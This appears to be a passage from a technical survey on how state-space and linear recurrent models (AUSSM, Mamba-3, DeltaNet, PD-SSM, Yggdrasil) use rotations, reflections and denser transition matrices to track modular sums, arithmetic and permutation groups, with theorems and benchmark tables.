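Rotating two real coordinates is the same as multiplying one complex coordinate by a number of modulus one, so a diagonal model with complex entries can rotate its state without mixing coordinates any further. Karuvally, Keller and colleagues (2025) build the Adaptive Unitary State Space Model (AUSSM) this way in *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unritary SSMs*. Its transition is exp(Δ_t A_t), where Δ_t is a step size and A_t is a matrix that depends on the current token. A_t is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. Its eigenvalues are therefore purely imaginary, so the eigenvalues of the transition have the form e^(iφ) for a real angle φ and lie on the unit circle for every token. The matrices for different tokens share the same eigenvectors, so the model can treat every transition as diagonal.

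To count ones modulo k, AUSSM starts with a state of 1 and multiplies it by e^(2πi/k) for each 1 in the input and by 1 for each 0. One layer is enough for any k. Karuvally and colleagues assume that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, a weaker requirement than finite precision. Logarithmic growth matches how the error accumulates, since an input twice as long needs an angle twice as accurate, which takes one more bit.

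Multipliers of modulus one neither shrink nor enlarge the state, which helps with long inputs. They also prevent an AUSSM layer from erasing anything, so rotations alone cannot multiply by 0, as modular arithmetic without brackets requires. Karuvally and colleagues therefore alternate AUSSM layers with Mamba layers, which can set a coordinate to zero.

### Mamba-3: rotations computed as rotary embeddings

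Mamba-2 simplified the transition even further than Mamba, multiplying all the state coordinates in one part of a layer by the same number between 0 and 1. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps this decay and adds rotations. The coordinates form pairs, and the current token determines the angle by which each pair turns. The transition is α_t R_t, where α_t is the decay and R_t is a matrix with 2 × 2 rotations along its diagonal. The layer keeps the state while turning it when α_t is close to 1, and erases the state when α_t is close to 0.

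Multiplying by all these rotation matrices at every step of the recurrence would require extra computation. Lahoti and colleagues avoid this with rotary position embedding (RoPE), a method from Transformers. A Transformer compares a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each earlier token. RoPE rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its token's position, so the comparison depends on the distance between the tokens.

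In Mamba-3, a vector B_i determines how token i writes to the state, and a vector C_t determines how the model reads the state at step t. For one pair of coordinates, let φ_t be the sum of all the angles up to step t. What token i wrote has turned by φ_t − φ_i by the time the model reads it, and

R(φ_t − φ_i) = R(φ_t) R(−φ_i).

The first factor depends only on the time of reading and the second only on the time of writing. The program can therefore rotate B_i back by φ_i, rotate C_t back by φ_t, and run the recurrence with only the decay α_t. In the example above, the summed angles after the first and third tokens are 216 and 288 degrees. The difference is 72 degrees, or one unit, which is the sum of the last two tokens, 4 + 2, modulo 5. AUSSM's fast algorithm relies on a similar factorisation. Both work because rotations in the same plane give the same result in any order, which suits addition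 but not tasks where the order matters.

The program's recurrence has only positive multipliers, but this does not conflict with the theorems about parity. The model keeps the summed angle φ_t separately as a running total, and sine and cosine then discard the full turns. Mamba-3 therefore has a built-in periodic function of the total, which an ordinary decoder would have to learn.

### Removing the rotation

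Lahoti and colleagues tested what the rotation contributes by training versions of Mamba-3 without it. They used one layer for parity and three for modular arithmetic, raised the maximum training length in stages from 40 to 160, and tested at length 256. For each model they tried two widths and eight learning rates and reported the best scaled accuracy, in per cent.

| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
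|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 100.00 | 98.51 | 87.75 |
| Mamba-3, standard RoPE | 1.56 | 20.70 | 2.62 |
| Mamba-3, no rotation | 2.27 | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.90 | 47.81 | 0.88 |
| Gated DeltaNet, range [−1, 1] | 100.00 | 99.25 | 93.50 |

Rotation helps only when the angle depends on the token. Standard RoPE rotates the state by angles that depend only on position, so it fails at parity for the same reason as S4D.

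The parity column cannot show that rotation is better than a minus sign, because rotating a state by 180 degrees is the same as multiplying it by −1. Arithmetic modulo 5 is a better test, but Gated DeltaNet, which adds a decay to DeltaNet, slightly outperforms Mamba-3 on it. Gated DeltaNet's individual transitions have only real eigenvalues, but with three layers it can combine reflections into rotations.

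The scores on arithmetic with brackets are surprisingly high for models with a fixed-size state, but they do not show that the models can handle brackets nested to any depth, which no finite automaton can do. Grazzi and colleagues' best score on this task was 0.260, from DeltaNet with the range [−1, 1]. They trained on sequences of at most 40 tokens, so the longer training sequences used for the higher-scoring models may account for part of the difference.

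### Oscillation or coupling?

Adding rotation to Mamba-3 also couples the coordinates in pairs, so the ablation leaves open whether the turning or the coupling is responsible for the gain. Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, separate the two by comparing Mamba-3's state to a weight on a spring. With little friction, which engineers call underdamped, the weight swings back and forth with shrinking swings. With a lot of friction, or overdamped, it creeps back to rest without swinging. Critical damping is the boundary between the two. The equation for the position H, without outside forces, is

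H″ + 2aH′ + (a² − κ)H = 0,

where a sets the decay. Its eigenvalues are −a ± √κ, which are complex if κ is negative and real otherwise. A negative κ gives Mamba-3's combination of decay and rotation. Setting κ to zero gives critical damping, and a positive value below a² gives overdamping. All three versions couple position and velocity, but only the first oscillates.

The discrete transition is the exponential of the continuous one. The exponential of a real number is positive, so the two versions that do not oscillate have only positive eigenvalues. The theorems therefore predict that one layer of either version will fail at parity and at counting modulo 3. Liang and Song used one layer for both tasks and three layers for arithmetic without brackets. In their Mod 3 task, the model counts the ones in a binary string. They followed Lahoti and colleagues' training procedure closely but tested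 at length 224.

| Model | Parity | Mod 3 | Arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdamped (Mamba-3) | 100.0 | 95.26 | 95.68 |
| Critically damped | 3.22 | 0.32 | 1.97 |
| Overdamped | 3.27 | 0.58 | 81.60 |
| Mamba-3, fixed rotation | 4.05 | 0.85 | 25.49 |
| Mamba-3, no rotation | 3.03 | 0.78 | 48.95 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 36.76 |

On parity and Mod 3, every version without token-dependent oscillation scores close to chance, so neither coupling the coordinates nor rotating them at a fixed rate is enough to solve these tasks. The table doesn't include a diagonal model with negative real multipliers, which the theorem predicts would solve parity but fail Mod 3. The evidence that rotation adds something beyond a minus sign in a diagonal model therefore still rests mainly on the theorem and on Mamba's low arithmetic score in Grazzi and colleagues' experiments.

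Liang and Song also looked at the angles that training had found. In one pair of coordinates from the parity model, a 0 changed the angle by 0.50 degrees and a 1 by 179.51 degrees, very close to the ideal 0 and 180. In a pair from the Mod 3 model, the changes were 0.21 and 119.78 degrees, very close to the ideal 0 and 120. Liang and Song selected these pairs and do not claim that every pair behaves this way, but the match is good evidence that training can find the rotation solution. The remaining error would matter on longer inputs. If the Mod 3 model relied on this pair alone, the error of 0.22 degrees for each 1 would add up to more than the 60-degree margin after 273 ones, which is more than a test string of length 224 can contain.

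### What Mamba-2's 47.81% means

Mamba-2 cannot compute parity, yet it scored 47.81% on arithmetic without brackets, which means it got about 58% of answers right, compared with 20% for guessing. It cannot be following the correct automaton, because evaluating 1 + 1 + 1 + … requires counting modulo 5, and Mamba-2's positive multipliers make that impossible for long inputs.

The plain total may explain this, though neither Lahoti and colleagues nor Liang and Song test that explanation. In parity, the number of ones grows in proportion to the length. A random string of 256 bits contains about 128 ones, while one of 160 bits, the longest in training, contains about 80. Nearly all the test totals are therefore larger than those the decoder learned to handle. In arithmetic, plus and minus signs partly cancel. If the two are equally common, the size of the total typically grows only with the square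 root of the length, so it is about 26% larger at length 256 than at length 160. A model that keeps the plain total and has learned the remainders for the training range would still get many arithmetic answers right.

This would explain why the overdamped model scored 81.60% on arithmetic but failed at Mod 3, where the total also grows with length. However, training does not reliably find such a partial solution. Mamba-3 without rotation scored 1.49% in Lahoti and colleagues' experiment and 48.95% in Liang and Song's. Testing the models on expressions without minus signs would help to check this explanation, because the totals would then grow as they do in parity.

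## Mixing state coordinates with reflections and denser matrices

When Grazzi and colleagues widened the eigenvalue range to [−1, 1], DeltaNet improved far more than Mamba on arithmetic modulo 5. A single DeltaNet transition has only real eigenvalues and cannot rotate the state, but DeltaNet can apply two different reflections in a row, which together make a rotation.

### Two reflections make a rotation

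A reflection of the plane fixes one line, the mirror, and reverses the direction perpendicular to it, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. If the mirror lies at angle α, the reflection moves a point at angle φ to angle 2α − φ.

Take a mirror at 0 degrees and then one at 36 degrees. The first reflection moves a point from φ to −φ, and the second moves it from −φ to 72 + φ. Together they turn every point by 72 degrees, which is one step of addition modulo 5. In matrix form, with the first reflection on the right,

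[0.31, 0.95; 0.95, −0.31] · [1, 0; 0, −1] = [0.31, −0.95; 0.95, 0.31].

Each factor has eigenvalues 1 and −1, while the product has the complex pair 0.31 ± 0.95i. Moving the second mirror to 36x degrees adds x instead of 1. For a general modulus m, mirrors 180/m degrees apart give a rotation of 360/m degrees.

Both factors are Householder reflections I − 2vv^T, where v is the unit vector perpendicular to the mirror, (0, 1) for the first and (−0.59, 0.81) for the second. DeltaNet with the wider range produces them when β = 1. Mamba with the same range can only reflect across the coordinate axes, and two such reflections give either no rotation or a 180° rotation.

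The eigenvalue also has to reach −1. Grazzi and colleagues prove that if each factor scales its direction v by a number strictly between −1 and 1, every eigenvalue of the product is either 1 or smaller than 1 in modulus. Any rotating part of the state then shrinks at every step. In the original range [0, 1], a product of two factors has no negative or complex eigenvalues. Three factors can produce a negative one. For example, the map that projects a point onto lines at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in turn has the eigenvalue −1/8. Each round flips the sign but shrinks the length to an eighth, so less than a billionth is left after ten rounds.

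### When negative eigenvalues are enough

A one-layer DeltaNet that applies one reflection per token cannot count ones modulo 5, because repeating a reflection undoes it. Grazzi and colleagues solve this with a second layer. The first layer flips the sign of its state at every token, which records whether the step number is odd or even. The second layer chooses its reflection from the token and this parity, so two ones in a row apply different reflections. For m = 5, with angles in degrees, an odd step with token x moves the angle φ to 36 − 72x − φ, and an even step moves it to 36 + 72x − φ.

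| Step | Token | New angle | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 0° | 0 |
| 1, odd | 3 | 36 − 216 − 0 = −180°, the same as 180° | 3 |
| 2, even | 4 | 36 + 288 − 180 = 144° | 2 |
| 3, odd | 2 | 36 − 144 − 144 = −252°, the same as 108° | 4 |

The remainder r lies at 72r degrees after an even number of steps and at 36 − 72r degrees after an odd number. A decoder that ignores the step bit must therefore tell ten directions apart, which reduces the angular error it can tolerate from 36 to 18 degrees.

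This construction and the impossibility theorems in the previous sections together establish exactly which running sums a model can keep when each token is one number to add and each of the model's reflections or multipliers has real eigenvalues between −1 and 1.

| Transition for one token | Layers | Moduli |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | One | 2 |
| Diagonal | Several | Powers of two |
| One reflection | One | 2 |
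| One reflection | Two | Every m |
| Two reflections | One | Every m |

### Groups in one layer, regular languages in many

Grazzi and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that one layer with finite precision can implement any automaton whose transitions form a group, if each token can apply enough reflections. In such an automaton, each token permutes the states. The proof uses matrices that permute the coordinates of the layer's state. Swapping coordinates i and j is a reflection whose vector v has 1/√2 in position i, −1/√2 in position j and zeros elsewhere. A permutation that moves k coordinates is a product of at most k − 1 swaps, so it needs at most k − 1 reflections.

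Adding 1 in Z_5 moves all five elements, which takes four swaps on a state of five numbers under this general recipe. That is more than necessary, so the theorem treats cyclic groups separately and shows that two reflections on a state of two numbers are enough for any Z_m.

Theorem 4 extends the result to every regular language. It uses the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition to break an automaton into a cascade of simpler ones, and each layer implements one of them. In these simpler automata, every token either permutes the states or resets them all to one state. The layer performs a reset by multiplying its state by the zero matrix and adding the new state through the term b. A product of generalised Householder matrices needs n factors to erase n coordinates, because each factor erases only one, whereas a single diagonal matrix can erase them all. Grazzi and colleagues see this as a reason to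 combine the two kinds of matrix, as Gated DeltaNet does.

Under this guarantee, an automaton with |Q| states may need up to 2^|Q| layers, and the network's width can also grow exponentially. Arithmetic modulo 5 without brackets needs 25 states, one for each pair, so the bound is about 33 million layers. Grazzi and colleagues conjecture that a better decomposition would make the number of layers grow at most linearly with the number of states. A single layer can follow any automaton if its matrices are allowed to lengthen the state vector, but language models avoid such matrices because repeated lengthening can make the recurrence unstable.

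### Spelling one operation over several tokens

A layer that applies one reflection per token can apply several reflections for an operation that spans several tokens. In the sum 3 + 2 + 4, each addition after the first number takes two tokens, a plus sign and a number. Suppose the plus sign reflects the state across a mirror at 0 degrees, and the number x reflects it across a mirror at 36x degrees. The state starts at 0 degrees, on the plus sign's mirror, so the missing plus sign before the 3 makes no difference.

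| Token | 3 | + | 2 | + | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 108° | 0° | 72° | 0° | 144° |
| New angle | 216° | 144° | 0° | 0° | 288° |
| Sum modulo 5 | 3 | | 0 | | 4 |

A plus sign and the number x after it together rotate the state by 72x degrees, so a single layer with one reflection per token can do this sum. Subtraction requires the mirror to be at −36x degrees, so the number's reflection must depend on the sign before it. The DeltaNet that Grazzi and colleagues trained on arithmetic can do this because a short convolution lets each transition depend on the current token and the previous three.

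An operation written as k tokens can permute up to k + 1 objects, but the experimental evidence that extra tokens help with cyclic groups is weak. In a single-run experiment on addition modulo 60, Grazzi and colleagues wrote each number as two tokens, and accuracy improved only marginally.

### Scores with and without brackets

Grazzi and colleagues trained three-layer models on arithmetic modulo 5, with three runs for each setting. The table gives scaled accuracies.

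| Model | Without brackets, best | Without brackets, median | With brackets, best | With brackets, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, range [0, 1] | 0.095 | 0.066 | 0.123 | 0.116 |
| Mamba, range [−1, 1] | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.116 | 0.098 |
| DeltaNet, range [0, 1] | 0.314 | 0.214 | 0.194 | 0.162 |
| DeltaNet, range [−1, 1] | 0.971 | 0.826 | 0.260 | 0.227 |

Without brackets, the median reaches 0.214 with either negative eigenvalues or state mixing alone, and 0.826 with both. This pattern is what the theory predicts, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because Mamba and DeltaNet also differ in other ways.

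The theorems do not cover arithmetic with brackets, because it is not a regular language. Low scores on it can also come from guessing, because scaled accuracy assumes that guesses are right 20% of the time, but multiplying by 0 makes 0 a more common answer than the others. If plus, minus and times are equally likely, between a quarter and a third of nested expressions equal 0, and a model that always answers 0 scores between 0.07 and 0.17. Only DeltaNet with the wider range scores clearly above this. When Grazzi and colleagues removed multiplication from the bracketed task, the median for this version of DeltaNet fell to 0.129 and the Transformer's fell from 0.064 to 0.025, which fits this explanation.

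### Why expressions are harder than sums

In a running sum, the current token alone determines how far the state rotates, but in an expression such as 2 − 3 − 3 × 2, the rotation also depends on the term that later tokens may still multiply. In November 2026, Shikder and colleagues split the memory this requires into two registers, one for the current product and one for the sum.

The powers of 2 modulo 5 cycle through 1, 2, 4 and 3, so the product register can be a complex number that represents these four products by angles of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Multiplying by 2, 4 or 3 rotates it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, respectively. The sum register uses the usual rotation in steps of 72 degrees. At each plus, minus or equals sign, the sum register rotates by an amount that depends on the product, and the product register resets for the next term.

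One way to handle subtraction is to start a new term at 1 after a plus sign and at −1 (4 modulo 5) after a minus sign. The example then runs as follows.

| Token | 2 | − | 3 | − | 3 | × | 2 | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product register | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | |
| Sum register | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

At each sign, the sum register adds the product as it stood just before that sign.

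Rotations alone are not enough because they cannot erase the old product, which the model must do when it starts a new term or multiplies by 0. After a 0, the product must stay at 0 until the next term.

Shikder and colleagues count the memory as three real numbers. It holds two complex numbers, which have four coordinates, but the sum always stays on the unit circle and so needs only an angle. With weights set by hand, this memory gave exact answers at every length up to 1,000, but training did not find the solution. Gradient descent would have to learn which power of 2 each number corresponds to, and both layers would have to learn the same code. Multiplication by zero makes this harder because it dominates the training signal.

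Each register is a diagonal recurrence with complex entries, so the task does not strictly require mixing beyond rotation. The main argument for denser matrices on this benchmark is that they make a working solution easier to learn.

### Larger blocks

A block-diagonal matrix divides the state into groups of coordinates and mixes freely within each group. Blocks of size 1 make the matrix diagonal, blocks of size 2 can rotate pairs of coordinates, and a single block covering the whole state makes the matrix dense. Fan, Chi and Rudnicky proposed block-diagonal transitions for regular languages in 2024.

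Shikder and colleagues cite Walker and colleagues' finding that accuracy on arithmetic without brackets rose from 37.7% with blocks of size two to 76.6% with blocks of size sixteen. Shikder and colleagues trained a model with a single dense 16 × 16 complex matrix that depends on the current and previous tokens. Its state holds 32 real numbers, although three are enough to solve the task. Its accuracy at lengths 40 to 256 averaged 99.3% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, close to the LSTM's 99.9%.

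*Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ebrahimi and Memisevic, 2025) compares block sizes in more detail. Its purely bilinear update has no added term b, and each entry of the transition matrix is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Multiplying the state by a constant therefore multiplies all later states by the same constant, so the program can rescale the state whenever it grows too large or too small without changing the computation.

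They trained one-layer models with a 256-coordinate state on sequences of length 2 to 10, tested them at length 500, and reported scaled accuracies. Their arithmetic task applies operations from left to right, without operator precedence, so its scores are not comparable with those of Grazzi and colleagues.

| Block size | Addition modulo 5 | Arithmetic modulo 5 | Arithmetic modulo 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
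| 1 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 256 (dense) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Blocks of two are enough for addition, as the rotation argument predicts, but not for the arithmetic task. A simple count may explain why that task needs larger blocks. After reading an operator, the model has to store the current remainder and which of the three operators to apply next. With one coordinate for each combination, this takes 15 coordinates modulo 5 and 75 modulo 25. The scores reach 1.00 between block sizes 8 and 64 modulo 5, and between 64 and 256 modulo 25, which is consistent with these counts. The count is only a guide, since a more efficient encoding can use fewer coordinates. Modulo 3, for example, the count is nine, but blocks of eight solved the task.

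Added terms can make training harder. Ebrahimi and Memisevic found that adding an input-dependent term to the rotation-only version of the model reduced its score on long additions modulo 5 from 1.00 to 0.00. The dense model performed equally well with and without such terms.

The drawback of the dense version is its size. With H state coordinates and D input coordinates, it has H²D weights, or about 16.8 million per layer when H and D are both 256. Dividing the matrix into B blocks reduces this by a factor of B. Ebrahimi and Memisevic also tried building the matrix from a limited number of simple factors. That version scored 1.00 on addition modulo 5 but only 0.37 on arithmetic modulo 5.

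### What mixing costs at each step

A parallel scan has to multiply transition matrices together as well as apply them to the state. Both operations take little compute with diagonal matrices, whose products are also diagonal, and much more with dense ones. Most of the proposed designs are meant to fall between the two.

DeltaProduct, by Siems and colleagues, applies several generalised Householder matrices for each token instead of DeltaNet's one. Two are enough to produce a rotation, and the computation needed to update the state grows in proportion to their number. Multiplying two transitions doubles the number of factors, so the products do not keep a simple form.

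*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (Terzić, Menet and colleagues, 2025) proposes PD-SSM, a model that avoids this growth. Its transition matrix is the product PD, where D is a diagonal matrix of complex numbers and P is a matrix of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each column. D scales and rotates each coordinate, and P then moves each one to a single position. Coordinates sent to the same position are added together. The product of two of these transition matrices also has at most one non-zero entry in each column, so multiplying them takes about as many steps as there are coordinates.

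To choose P, the model averages a few trained matrices, using weights that depend on the token, then sets the largest entry in each column to 1 and the rest to 0. This last step has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth approximation. Generating P is the main reason PD-SSM runs more slowly than a diagonal model.

One PD-SSM layer with N coordinates can follow any automaton with N states, a much smaller bound than in Grazzi and colleagues' Theorem 4. The bound is smaller because coordinates can merge. Suppose a model must remember the first symbol of a binary string and uses one coordinate each for "nothing read yet", "the first was 0" and "the first was 1". Reading a 0 sends the first two coordinates to the same place, so it takes the vector (1, 1, 0), of length 1.41, to (0, 2, 0), of length 2. Products of reflections cannot do this because they never lengthen a vector.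 In use, only one coordinate is active at a time, so the state does not grow.

Santoni (2026), in *Yggdrasil*, proves that this lengthening is unavoidable in a single layer. If the transitions depend only on the current token, never lengthen a vector and reach only finitely many states, one layer cannot remember the first symbol, because the same symbol would have to write to the state at the first step and leave it unchanged afterwards. For the same reason, such a layer cannot do arithmetic with precedence.

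Santoni's model, also called Yggdrasil, solves the problem with a second layer that chooses its transition from a stored bank of 2^D matrices. A decision tree selects the matrix by making D yes-or-no comparisons on the current token and the state of the layer below. The sum register needs the lower layer's state because its rotation depends on the product register. The choice never depends on the layer's own earlier state, so the recurrence stays linear and a parallel scan still works. Each stored matrix combines rotations in small blocks with multipliers between −1 and 1, which can also erase state.

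The table compares the approximate number of multiplications for a state of N numbers.

| Design | Transition for one token | To update the state | To multiply two transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Diagonal | N | N |
| DeltaProduct | k generalised Householder matrices | 2kN | Grows with the number of factors |
| Fan and colleagues | Dense blocks of size b | bN | b²N |
| PD-SSM | One non-zero entry per column | N | N |
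| Full bilinear | One dense matrix | N² | N³ |
| Yggdrasil | A stored matrix with rotating blocks of size b | bN, plus D comparisons | b²N |

For N = 256, multiplying two transition matrices takes 256 multiplications if they are diagonal, about 65,000 if they have blocks of sixteen, and about 16.8 million if they are dense. DeltaNet and DeltaProduct use a different parallel algorithm that avoids multiplying out their matrices. According to Terzić and colleagues, this algorithm's total work grows with the square of the sequence length, but it allows more parallel computation and makes better use of memory.

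Terzić and colleagues also compared many of these designs on cycle navigation (a running sum modulo 5) and on arithmetic without brackets. The models had two layers. The table gives their mean accuracy over five runs, in per cent. Guessing gives 20%.

| Model | Cycle navigation | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 50.7 | 38.1 |
| Complex diagonal (PD-SSM without P) | 90.4 | 59.9 |
| DeltaNet, range [−1, 1] | 47.3 | 63.9 |
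| Gated DeltaProduct, range [−1, 1] | 61.4 | 58.0 |
| Dense blocks of four | 100.0 | 45.6 |
| PD-SSM | 99.5 | 96.2 |

Removing P from PD-SSM lowers accuracy by 9 points on the sum and by 36 on arithmetic. Dense blocks of four solve the sum perfectly but fail at arithmetic. Both results fit the view that rotation is enough for sums, while learning expressions requires more mixing. These accuracies are the best each run reached on the longer sequences during training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

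DeltaNet's 63.9% accuracy is 0.55 when scaled, well below the median of 0.826 that Grazzi and colleagues report for three layers. DeltaProduct's result also depends on the experiment. Santoni tuned the size and settings of each model separately for each task, kept the best of three runs, and tested that run on new sequences. In that comparison, DeltaProduct with two or four factors, PD-SSM and Yggdrasil all got at least 90% of arithmetic answers right.

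Even with this tuning, DeltaProduct reached only 71% on cycle navigation with two factors and 68% with four. Two reflections in one layer are enough for this task by Theorem 3, so the failure must come from training or accumulated error. Oddly, the same models do well on arithmetic, which includes addition modulo 5. An expression of 256 tokens contains at most 128 operations, while a cycle navigation sequence of that length can contain 256 moves, so errors may accumulate less in arithmetic.

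Yggdrasil solved both tasks. When Santoni made all the experts in a layer share one transition, or gave the tree only the current token as input, Yggdrasil's accuracy on arithmetic fell to chance. This is good evidence that the upper layer needs the state of the layer below as input. Reading only one stored matrix per layer keeps each step fast, but the whole bank of matrices takes up memory. Santoni's largest text model occupies 681 megabytes, compared with 1.5 megabytes for ordinary models that read the same number of weights at each step.

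## Groups in which order matters, and what stacked diagonal layers can do

Token order does not affect a running sum, but it matters in S_3, the smallest non-Abelian group. Two of its operations on a row of objects A, B and C are a swap, which exchanges the first two objects, and a shift, which moves every object one place to the right and the last one to the front. A swap followed by a shift turns ABC into BAC and then CBA, while a shift followed by a swap turns ABC into CAB and then ACB.

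Swaps and shifts together produce all six arrangements. Two swaps cancel, and so do three shifts in the same direction. A swap followed by a shift to the right has the same effect as a shift to the left followed by a swap.

### One diagonal layer

A diagonal transition multiplies each coordinate by its own number, and two multiplications give the same result in either order. Without the added term b(x), "swap, shift" and "shift, swap" therefore leave a diagonal layer in the same state. A decoder that also receives the latest token could still distinguish them, but not once both are followed by the same token. If that token leaves the objects in place, the correct answers still differ, but the decoder receives the same state and token in both cases.

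Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, at finite precision, a single layer with complex diagonal transitions can track a group if and only if the group is Abelian, however powerful the functions A, b and dec are. The added term does not remove this limit, even though affine updates need not commute. For example, doubling h and then adding 1 gives 2h + 1, while adding 1 and then doubling gives 2h + 2.

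The proof considers each coordinate separately. If a token updates a coordinate h to λh + b, repeating that token makes h converge to a fixed point, grow without bound, drift steadily, rotate about a centre, or stay still.

A coordinate that some token shrinks, grows or drifts is useless for tracking a group. Repeating any member of a finite group enough times gives the identity, which takes three repetitions for a shift, for example. Repeating that token any multiple of that number of times therefore leaves the correct answer unchanged, but a long run drives the coordinate to its fixed point or to infinity and destroys whatever it held. The model must still answer correctly after the run, so the other coordinates have to hold everything it needs.

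The remaining coordinates only rotate. Suppose one token applies h → −h, a half turn about 0, and another applies h → 2 − h, a half turn about 1. Applying the first and then the second takes h to h + 2, so repeating the pair sends the coordinate to infinity. The same happens with other angles, because repeating each token some number of times makes the rotations cancel and leaves only a displacement. All tokens must therefore rotate a given useful coordinate about the same centre, so their rotations commute.

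The assumption of finite precision is essential here. In exact arithmetic, the two half turns can track S_3 if they stand for swapping the first two objects and swapping the last two. Alternating the two swaps, three times each, returns the objects to their starting order but moves h by 6. A decoder could recover the arrangement from h/2 modulo 3 and a second coordinate that records whether the number of swaps is odd, much as parity can be computed from the plain total.

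Every finite Abelian group is a product of cyclic groups, and a separate rotating coordinate can track each factor. For Z_2 × Z_4, one coordinate moves in half turns and the other in quarter turns.

### Splitting a group into commutative factors

A second layer helps because its multipliers can depend on the state of the first. Shakerinava and colleagues' main theorem states exactly how much each layer adds. A model with k complex diagonal layers can track a group G at finite precision if and only if there is a chain of subgroups

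G = G_k ⊵ G_(k-1) ⊵ … ⊵ G_1 ⊵ G_0 = {e},

in which each subgroup is normal in the one before it and each quotient G_(i+1)/G_i is Abelian. Here e is the identity. A subgroup N is normal if g n g^(-1) is in N for every n in N and every g in the larger group. The quotient treats two members as the same if they differ only by a member of N.

In S_3, the normal subgroup consists of the shifts by zero, one or two places, which form a copy of Z_3. Ignoring the shifts leaves only whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which is Z_2. S_3 therefore has two commutative factors and needs two layers.

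| Group | Members | Commutative factors | Diagonal layers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z_m | m | Z_m | 1 |
| S_3 | 6 | Z_2, Z_3 | 2 |
| A_4, the even permutations of four objects | 12 | Z_3, Z_2 × Z_2 | 2 |
| S_4 | 24 | Z_2, Z_3, Z_2 × Z_2 | 3 |
| A_5, the even permutations of five objects | 60 | No such chain | No number is enough |
| S_5 | 120 | No such chain | No number is enough |

Shakerinava and colleagues show that k layers are enough by having the first layer track the outermost quotient. That layer then passes a corrected token, which belongs to the smaller group, to the layers above.

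The proof that fewer layers are not enough removes one layer at a time. The first layer's useful coordinates only turn about fixed centres, so "a, b" and "b, a" have the same effect on them, and the layer can hold only a commutative summary of the input. The proof then restricts the input to sequences that return the first layer to its starting state. On these sequences the second layer behaves like a single layer, so it too can hold only a commutative summary of them. The only commutative quotient of A_5 is the trivial group, which has a single member. The first layer can therefore hold nothing useful about the running product in A_5, and neither can any layer above it.

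This result does not rest on any unproved conjecture, unlike the complexity argument about S_5 in the next section.

### Two layers for S_3

Shakerinava and colleagues also give a two-layer model for S_3. Each token stands for either no swap or one swap, followed by a shift of zero, one or two places. The first layer is a parity layer. Its state p starts at 1, and each swap multiplies it by −1. The second layer's state is a point on a circle that turns by 120 degrees for each place shifted, forwards if p is 1 and backwards if p is −1. Neither layer uses an added term.

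| Token | start | shift | swap | shift | swap, then shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | ABC | CAB | ACB | BAC | CAB |
| First layer, p | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second layer, angle | 0° | 120° | 120° | 0° | 120° |

To read the answer, the decoder starts from ABC, shifts it right once for every 120 degrees, and then swaps the first two objects if p is −1. After the third token, for instance, the angle is 0 degrees and p is −1, which gives BAC. The method works because a swap followed by a right shift has the same effect as a left shift followed by a swap. We can therefore move all the swaps to the end if we reverse each shift that a swap passes.

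The second layer has to use the value of p after the current token's swap. With the value from before the swap, the last token in the example would turn the point backwards to 240 degrees, and the decoder would output BCA instead of CAB.

Both layers are diagonal, and each is linear in its own state. Token order affects the result only because the first layer's state determines the second layer's multiplier.

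### What training found

Shakerinava and colleagues then trained one-layer and two-layer models on nine groups. The training sequences grew from length 2 to length 60, and the test sequences had up to 1,000 tokens. For each model they tried several state sizes, learning rates and schedules with three random seeds, and kept the best result. The table gives the longest length, from 100 upwards, at which accuracy was above 90%. Where a model did not reach 90% even at length 100, the entry is "impossible" if a theorem rules out a solution that works at all lengths, and "not found" otherwise.

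| Group | Mamba, range [−1, 1], one layer | Two layers | AUSSM, one layer | Two layers | Nonlinear RNN, one layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z_2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Z_6 | Impossible | Impossible | 940 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Z_24 | Impossible | Impossible | 260 | 160 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Z_60 | Impossible | Impossible | 240 | Not found | Not found | Not found |
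| Z_2 × Z_4 | Impossible | 360 | 200 | Not found | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Z_3 × Z_6 | Impossible | Impossible | 200 | 200 | Not found | Not found |
| S_3 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Not found | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A_4 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Not found | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A_5 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Not found | Not found |

The original Mamba failed on every group, as the theory predicts. (The paper is inconsistent about the two-layer RNN on A_4, which succeeds in its table but counts as a failure in its text.)

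The one-layer results for the diagonal models fully match the theory. Mamba with the wider range tracks only Z_2, while AUSSM, which can rotate its state, tracks all six Abelian groups and none of the others. With a second layer, Mamba also tracks Z_2 × Z_4, so a trained model can sometimes use the added depth.

Two layers are enough for S_3 and A_4, but the two-layer AUSSM learned neither. It also did worse than the one-layer model on five of the six Abelian groups. Since the second layer could pass on the first layer's answer, this decline must come from training. Shakerinava and colleagues also tested a simplified AUSSM without the step size and the added term, neither of which a group requires. This version passed all six Abelian groups at both depths but also failed on S_3 and A_4.

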